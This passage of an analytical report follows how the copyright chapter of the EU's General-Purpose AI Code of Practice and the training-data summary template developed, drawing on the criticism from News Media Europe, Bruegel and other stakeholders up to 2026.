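The final code then dropped the measure, as Slaughter and May confirmed in a comparison of the two texts. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair told the last plenary that the drafters were considering deleting the due diligence duties because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. Criticism from rightsholders, who had wanted a stronger measure, may have contributed to the deletion.

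Two parts of the final text still address outside data. The duties on lawful access and opt-outs apply when someone else runs a crawler on the signatory's behalf, so a company cannot avoid them by hiring a contractor. For material that third parties have already collected, Measure 1.3 only confirms that copyright law continues to apply and does not commit the signatory to ask any questions.

Signatories arguably still have to do some checking of the datasets they buy or download. Article 53(1)(c) is not limited to crawling, and Measure 1.1 requires a copyright compliance policy for every model the signatory places on the EU market. A policy that ignored those datasets would be hard to defend under that wording. But the AI Office would have to rely on this general duty alone, and providers could reply that the specific measure was deleted.

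### Output that infringes copyright

Preventing infringing output is a separate issue from acquiring training data lawfully. The first draft encouraged signatories to require companies that built products on their models to promise measures against repeated output identical or recognisably similar to protected works. AI providers and civil society organisations objected that Article 53(1)(c) applies to model providers, not to these downstream products. COMMUNIA also feared that filters would block lawful quotation and parody.

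The second draft shifted the duty's focus to the model itself. Signatories would make best efforts to prevent overfitting, or training a model so closely on particular examples that it can reproduce them. They would also prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms. COMMUNIA still objected that similar output is not always infringing, since anyone may use an artistic style and two people can independently create similar works. Some working group participants added that a model might need such overfitting to fulfil its purpose.

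Under the third draft, signatories would make reasonable efforts to limit the risk that a model memorised protected content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". The draft no longer required open-source models to come with a ban on infringing uses. News Media Europe saw no meaningful due diligence here either, and no justification for its absence. The word "repeatedly" supports that criticism, because a model could have produced an infringing copy of an article once without the measure applying.

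The final code omits the earlier reference to memorisation. According to COMMUNIA, the chair explained that memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. Measure 1.4 instead commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. It also drops the word "repeatedly". Signatories must also ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the signatory builds its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company.

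The measure now names prevention as the safeguards' aim, but they remain an obligation of means. The measure does not specify a technique or an acceptable failure rate, so a publisher that obtains one copied article from a chatbot has not proved a breach of the code. The publisher may have a better case under copyright law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that memorised song lyrics reproduced by a model were infringing copies.

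The technical safeguards in Measure 1.4 refer to training content, which creates another problem for newspapers. When a chatbot fetches today's article to answer a question, that article may not have been in the model's training data, so the safeguards do not clearly cover the answer, even if it copies the article closely. Advocate General Szpunar saw possible infringement in such live answers in *Like Company v Google*. Banning infringing uses in the terms does little to help when the user has only asked an ordinary question about the news.

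### Complaints

Under the second draft, signatories would name a contact point and accept complaints that specific works had been used in training without authorisation or an applicable exception. This is the complaint a newspaper would most want to make. Small and medium-sized companies would need a contact point but would not have to accept such complaints.

The third draft changed the subject of complaints to breaches of the copyright chapter. It removed the exemption for small firms and allowed authorised representatives, including collective management organisations, to complain on behalf of rightsholders. But signatories could refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and no provision expressly required them to act on the rest.

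News Media Europe's own statement of 27 March does not list the complaint mechanism among its objections, although it describes the list as incomplete. In the joint statement of 28 March, the 38 organisations objected that the mechanism covered only complaints about the code and did not specify how providers should resolve them. They called it "an empty gesture".

The final text addresses the second half of that criticism. Signatories must now deal with complaints diligently, fairly and within a reasonable time. The only exceptions are complaints that clearly have no basis and those that repeat one the signatory has already answered for the same rightsholder. They can no longer reject a complaint as "excessive". Complaints can still only concern the signatory's commitments under the chapter.

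This works reasonably well for a newspaper whose server logs record a signatory's crawler fetching pages disallowed by robots.txt. The newspaper can name the crawler, the pages and the times, which should meet the requirement that complaints be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The publisher in the paywall example has no breach to complain about, even if it can prove that the signatory copied its article from the unlisted site, because the signatory has broken no commitment about lawful access or opt-outs. News Media Europe could complain only as the authorised representative of an affected rightsholder.

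The signatory also judges complaints about its own conduct. The code sets no deadline in days and provides no appeal to an outside body. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that there is no third-party audit and no sanction short of enforcement under the AI Act.

Enforcement under the AI Act became possible on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has since launched its own complaint tool and sent its first formal information requests to providers on 24 August. The tool may give publishers another route for complaints, and these steps at least give signatories a reason to take a well-documented complaint seriously.

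### The argument that the drafts were too strict

The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel also criticised the third draft, but unlike rightsholders, it thought the draft restricted AI training too much. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) accepts that models should not reproduce protected works directly or train on pirated content, and objects mainly to the opt-out. By its figures, opt-outs covered 25 to 30 per cent of online content and were increasing, so developers would have to do without a large amount of data or pay for it.

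Bruegel doubts that licensing can solve this. A developer can negotiate with a few large publishers, but not with millions of rightsholders, and start-ups may be unable to afford the fees. Collective licensing would only pass the work of finding and negotiating with rightsholders to an intermediary. This would lead to biased training data, weaker models and less competition. This is a serious objection to the Article 4 opt-out, but the Code's drafters had no power to remove the opt-out.

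Bruegel also claims that training alone does no economic harm to rightsholders. News Media Europe's June 2026 submission cites Spanish market research in which only about one in 434 sessions with AI tools led to a visit to a publisher's site. That figure is worrying for newspapers, but it does not test Bruegel's claim, because it measures how people use AI services. It cannot show how much of any loss comes from training rather than from live answers that draw on current articles.

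Bruegel's aims were opposite to the rightsholders', but it noticed some of the same gaps. It pointed out that the third draft was more lenient on data from third parties, including research bodies to which opt-outs do not apply. It also pointed out that a developer can train a new model on material extracted from an existing one, without crawling the original articles, which News Media Europe's March statement had not mentioned. The final code has no specific measure on this kind of training either.

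## Disclosure of training data and the verdict on the final code

A newspaper can tell from its server logs that a crawler ignored robots.txt, but not whether the crawler's operator used the articles to train a model. The logs don't help if the provider got the articles from another site or from someone else's dataset. In its June 2026 submission, News Media Europe called it "virtually impossible" to know what a language model has used unless the provider discloses it. Researchers can test a model from outside, as the Utrecht team did with ChatGPT, but the association says this is costly and that the platforms' technical measures obstruct it.

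If a publisher cannot find out whether a provider used its articles, it cannot tell whether its opt-out worked. It also has little evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit and is at a disadvantage when negotiating a licence.

### The copyright policy

The second draft would have committed signatories to "public transparency" about their copyright policy and to publishing adequate information on how they handled opt-outs. The third draft weakened both commitments, as COMMUNIA notes, and only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of the policy, a step that Slaughter and May described as "no longer mandatory".

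News Media Europe objected in March 2025 that the lack of public transparency about these policies would make compliance harder to assess. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that the wider coalition of rightsholders made a similar complaint the next day. These objections had no effect on this point. The final text published by the European Commission requires signatories to describe their policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company, but they are still only "encouraged" to publish a summary.

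Measure 1.3 of the final code commits signatories to publish information about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs. COMMUNIA therefore went slightly too far in concluding that the code had dropped all public disclosure commitments, which it called a missed opportunity. The rest of a signatory's copyright policy can stay private, including how the company vets third-party datasets and tries to prevent infringing output. Even a fully public policy would have had limited value to a newspaper, because it would describe the company's procedures and not the articles in its training data.

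### What the template requires

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must use the template, including providers of open-source models and companies that have not signed the code. It divides the summary into general information, data sources and data processing, and much of it consists of tick-boxes and narrative descriptions. To report the amount of text, for example, a provider can choose one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

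How much a newspaper can learn from a summary depends on how its articles reached the model.

| Route to the model | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Its own crawler, from a site in the top 10% of domains | The domain name, the crawler's name and the overall collection period |
| Its own crawler, from any other site | A description of the types of site crawled |
| A large public dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
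| A smaller public dataset | A general description |
| A licence from rightsholders | That it has such licences, and for which media, such as text or images |
| Another private dataset | The name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Live retrieval to answer a question | Nothing, unless the model learns from the material |

The "top 10%" is a share of the number of domains, ranked by how much content the provider scraped from each. A provider that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A national newspaper with a large online archive has a fair chance of appearing on a big provider's list, but a small local title is much more likely to be missing. The template also does not specify whether providers should measure size in bytes, tokens or something else, as the law firm WilmerHale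 notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* (2025).

A newspaper that finds its domain on the list does not learn which articles the provider used or when it collected them. If the newspaper opted out halfway through the collection period, it cannot tell whether the crawler stopped. If the articles came from a pirate site, only the pirate site's domain could appear on the list.

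Public datasets have a threshold too, and count as large only if they exceed 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used. In its 2026 submission, News Media Europe says that the Estonian Language Institute, a state research body, compiled some 4 billion words without permission from press publishers, put the collection online and sent it to several recipients, including Meta. The submission does not show that Meta trained a model on it. If a provider used the collection alongside a trillion words of other public text, the collection would make up about 0.4% of the total, so the provider would not have to name it.

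The template makes up for some of what the code lost. It requires providers to describe how they respected opt-outs, including which protocols they and, where applicable, their dataset suppliers honoured. The final code has no specific commitment to ask suppliers about this. The template also applies to companies that rejected the code, which makes it more useful to publishers than News Media Europe's press release of the same day suggests.

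### Four demands and the Commission's defence

In that press release, News Media Europe called the template "nothing more than a smokescreen" that made it nearly impossible to determine whether a provider had used journalistic content, especially from behind paywalls. It made four demands:

- Providers should disclose every domain they scrape.
- They should itemise licensed and unlicensed datasets.
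- Rightsholders should have a binding right to information on request, with deadlines and penalties.
- Providers that fail to comply in good faith should face clear consequences.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated. The association called the domain lists "cherry-picked", but domains are selected by size. It also said that companies could avoid disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets, but the template contains no such general exemption. The Commission considered trade secrets when it decided how much detail each part would require, which is why providers disclose so little about licensed and private datasets.

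The third demand concerns a real weakness. If a domain is not on the list, the Commission only recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used its content, so a provider can ignore the request without breaching the template. The Commission refers rightsholders to other remedies, such as the right to information in the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. But that right applies in infringement proceedings, and a publisher may need the information to decide whether to start them.

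The Commission's main defence is that the AI Act requires a summary. The association stressed that, under Recital 107, the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights, but the recital also says it should be "generally comprehensive" in scope "instead of technically detailed". The Commission rejected disclosure of individual works on that basis. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the result as a "careful balancing exercise" between transparency and trade secrets, and notes that the drafting drew on more than 430 consultation responses and later comments from 111 stakeholders.

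The recital is a good reason to refuse a list of every article, but a weaker reason to refuse a list of all scraped domains. A longer list of domain names would be no more technical than the present one, and providers may already supply the list as a downloadable file. The Commission would have to rely on trade secrets alone, and it has not explained why the top 10% of domains can be public when the other 90% must stay confidential.

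On the fourth demand, the AI Act already allowed fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the disclosure duty. Those fines do not apply to a provider that declines to answer a voluntary request.

### From participant to opponent

News Media Europe had turned against the code four months before the template came out. In a statement on 27 March 2025, it said that the copyright chapter had "gone from bad to worse" and questioned the quality, independence and fairness of the consultation. It suspected a political agenda based on the belief that weaker intellectual property rules would make Europe more competitive. It accused the drafters of repeatedly ignoring feedback and feared that the code would become "backdoor legislation".

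The association concluded that "no code is better than this code". It asked the Commission and the member states not to endorse the chapter as it stood, and asked the responsible commissioners to step in if the AI Office could not fix it. But it also offered to keep talking to reach "a workable compromise".

News Media Europe's statement offers no evidence of a political agenda, and the drafters' restrictive reading of the law does not prove one. A later complaint about access gives more support to the charge of unfairness. When the final code appeared in July, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to the Commission that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. Andrews quotes the letter in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If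 the report was correct, providers had an advantage at the end of the process that rightsholders could reasonably resent.

The technology industry also objected to the third draft, for the opposite reason. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* describes an open letter from twelve digital associations that called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step and its reporting obligations too cumbersome. The Commission told Meyer that the code was a compromise and that it would wait for the final draft before deciding on approval. The associations were writing about the whole code, most of which did not concern copyright. Their complaint about reporting could be right even if the copyright measures were too weak, so opposition from both sides does not show that the compromise was fair.

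### The joint verdict of July 2025

News Media Europe's verdict on the final code comes from the rightsholder coalition's joint statement of 30 July. PPC Land's *European creators reject AI Act implementation measures* (2025) names another association, the European Publishers Council, as the coalition's leader.

In the statement, published on News Media Europe's site, the organisations rejected the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines for providers. They said the code did not strike "a fair and workable balance" and the template would not give sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training. They mainly argued that Parliament and the member states had written Article 53(1)(c) and (d) to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but the Commission had largely ignored them "to the sole benefit" of AI companies. They also argued that the cultural sectors, which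 they said provided nearly 7% of EU GDP and almost 17 million jobs, were being sacrificed.

The statement called on the Commission to revisit the whole package and enforce Article 53 meaningfully. It also called on Parliament and the member states, as the AI Act's legislators, to challenge how the Commission had run the process.

The statement is a thin assessment of the copyright chapter. It discusses none of the measures and does not acknowledge that the duties on opt-out protocols and complaints were firmer in the final text than in March. But in a press release that Andrews cites, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that the provisions on opt-outs and complaints had got worse, which from the technology industry's side meant stricter.

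Other judgments were mixed. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) supported the joint statement and quoted Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV, who said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, said members had secured important copyright protections in the final draft, but providers had also won concessions. He also joined the members' letter criticising the last-minute removal of provisions on public transparency. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) judged that the changes would maintain AI growth for now but create new challenges.

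### Approval and signatures

The Commission approved the code on 1 August 2025, two days after the joint statement. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports the Commission's opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the code adequate. News Media Europe had asked both the Commission and the member states to withhold their endorsement.

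Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, including Anthropic.

Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no commitments under the copyright chapter either. Both companies still have to meet the AI Act's copyright and disclosure duties, but a newspaper cannot accuse them of breaking the code if their crawlers ignore its robots.txt file.

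### The demands of 2026

The European Parliament gave publishers much of what they wanted on disclosure, but only in a non-binding resolution. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, calls for an itemised list of every copyright-protected item used in training. It also proposes that a trusted intermediary, possibly the EU Intellectual Property Office, notify rightsholders when AI companies use their content.

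News Media Europe and two other press associations welcomed the vote the same day, but Parliament's opinion of the copyright chapter was much milder than theirs. Parliament welcomed the chapter's "direction of travel", noted remaining shortcomings, and urged signatories to publish their copyright policies and set time limits for handling complaints. It also praised commitments on dataset documentation, although none of the final chapter's five measures deals with that.

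In June the association adopted Parliament's call for itemised disclosure and asked for the same transparency when a chatbot retrieves articles to answer questions. AI companies would have to keep detailed records of the copyrighted content they use, and the law would state that identifying this content reveals no trade secret. The association wanted these duties to apply wherever a model was trained, and it wanted non-compliant models kept off the EU market. It dismissed the claim that such disclosure is technically impossible, but did not describe a system that would work for a model trained on trillions of words.

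News Media Europe had also changed its legal strategy. In 2024 it had asked for a targeted reopening of the Copyright Directive, but it now preferred new, targeted legislation where that could achieve the same aims without reopening the directive.

The association also renewed its 2024 request for a presumption of use, which would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. Parliament supports such a presumption too, but its version applies when a provider has not fully met the transparency duties that the resolution calls for. News Media Europe prefers the approach of a French legislative proposal, which requires only some indication that makes it plausible that the work was used. A chatbot answer containing a distinctive passage from an investigation might be enough, even if the provider had published everything the law required.

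The French approach would help publishers sooner, because it does not require itemised disclosure to become law first. But it could also wrongly implicate a provider. A chatbot may reproduce the facts of a scoop because it was trained on other newspapers' reports, and a provider with poor records would struggle to prove that it never used the original. Much would depend on how strong an indication the courts required.

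A presumption of use would not decide the whole case, because a provider could admit using an article and still rely on the mining exception. The publisher's opt-out would then remain in dispute. News Media Europe accepts that the presumption "would not amount to an automatic finding of infringement". Parliament's resolution is less clear, since one recital links the presumption directly to the legal consequences of infringement.

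The European Commission committed itself to little in its reply to Parliament, which is in a file dated 27 July 2026. It defended the template, repeated its recommendation that providers answer requests voluntarily, and promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get information. It also said it would investigate ways to strengthen their position in enforcement. It neither accepted nor rejected the presumption of use, although it listed the relevant paragraph among those it was answering. The reply refers to early June 2026 as still in the future, so officials probably wrote it before the association's June submission arrived, and it should not be read as a response to that submission.

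The AI Office can now order corrections to training-data summaries and impose fines. Its information requests of August 2026 are not findings that a provider broke its copyright duties. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a model used a particular work. Summaries for models already on the market before August 2025 are not due until August 2027, and providers may leave gaps in them if they can justify the gaps.
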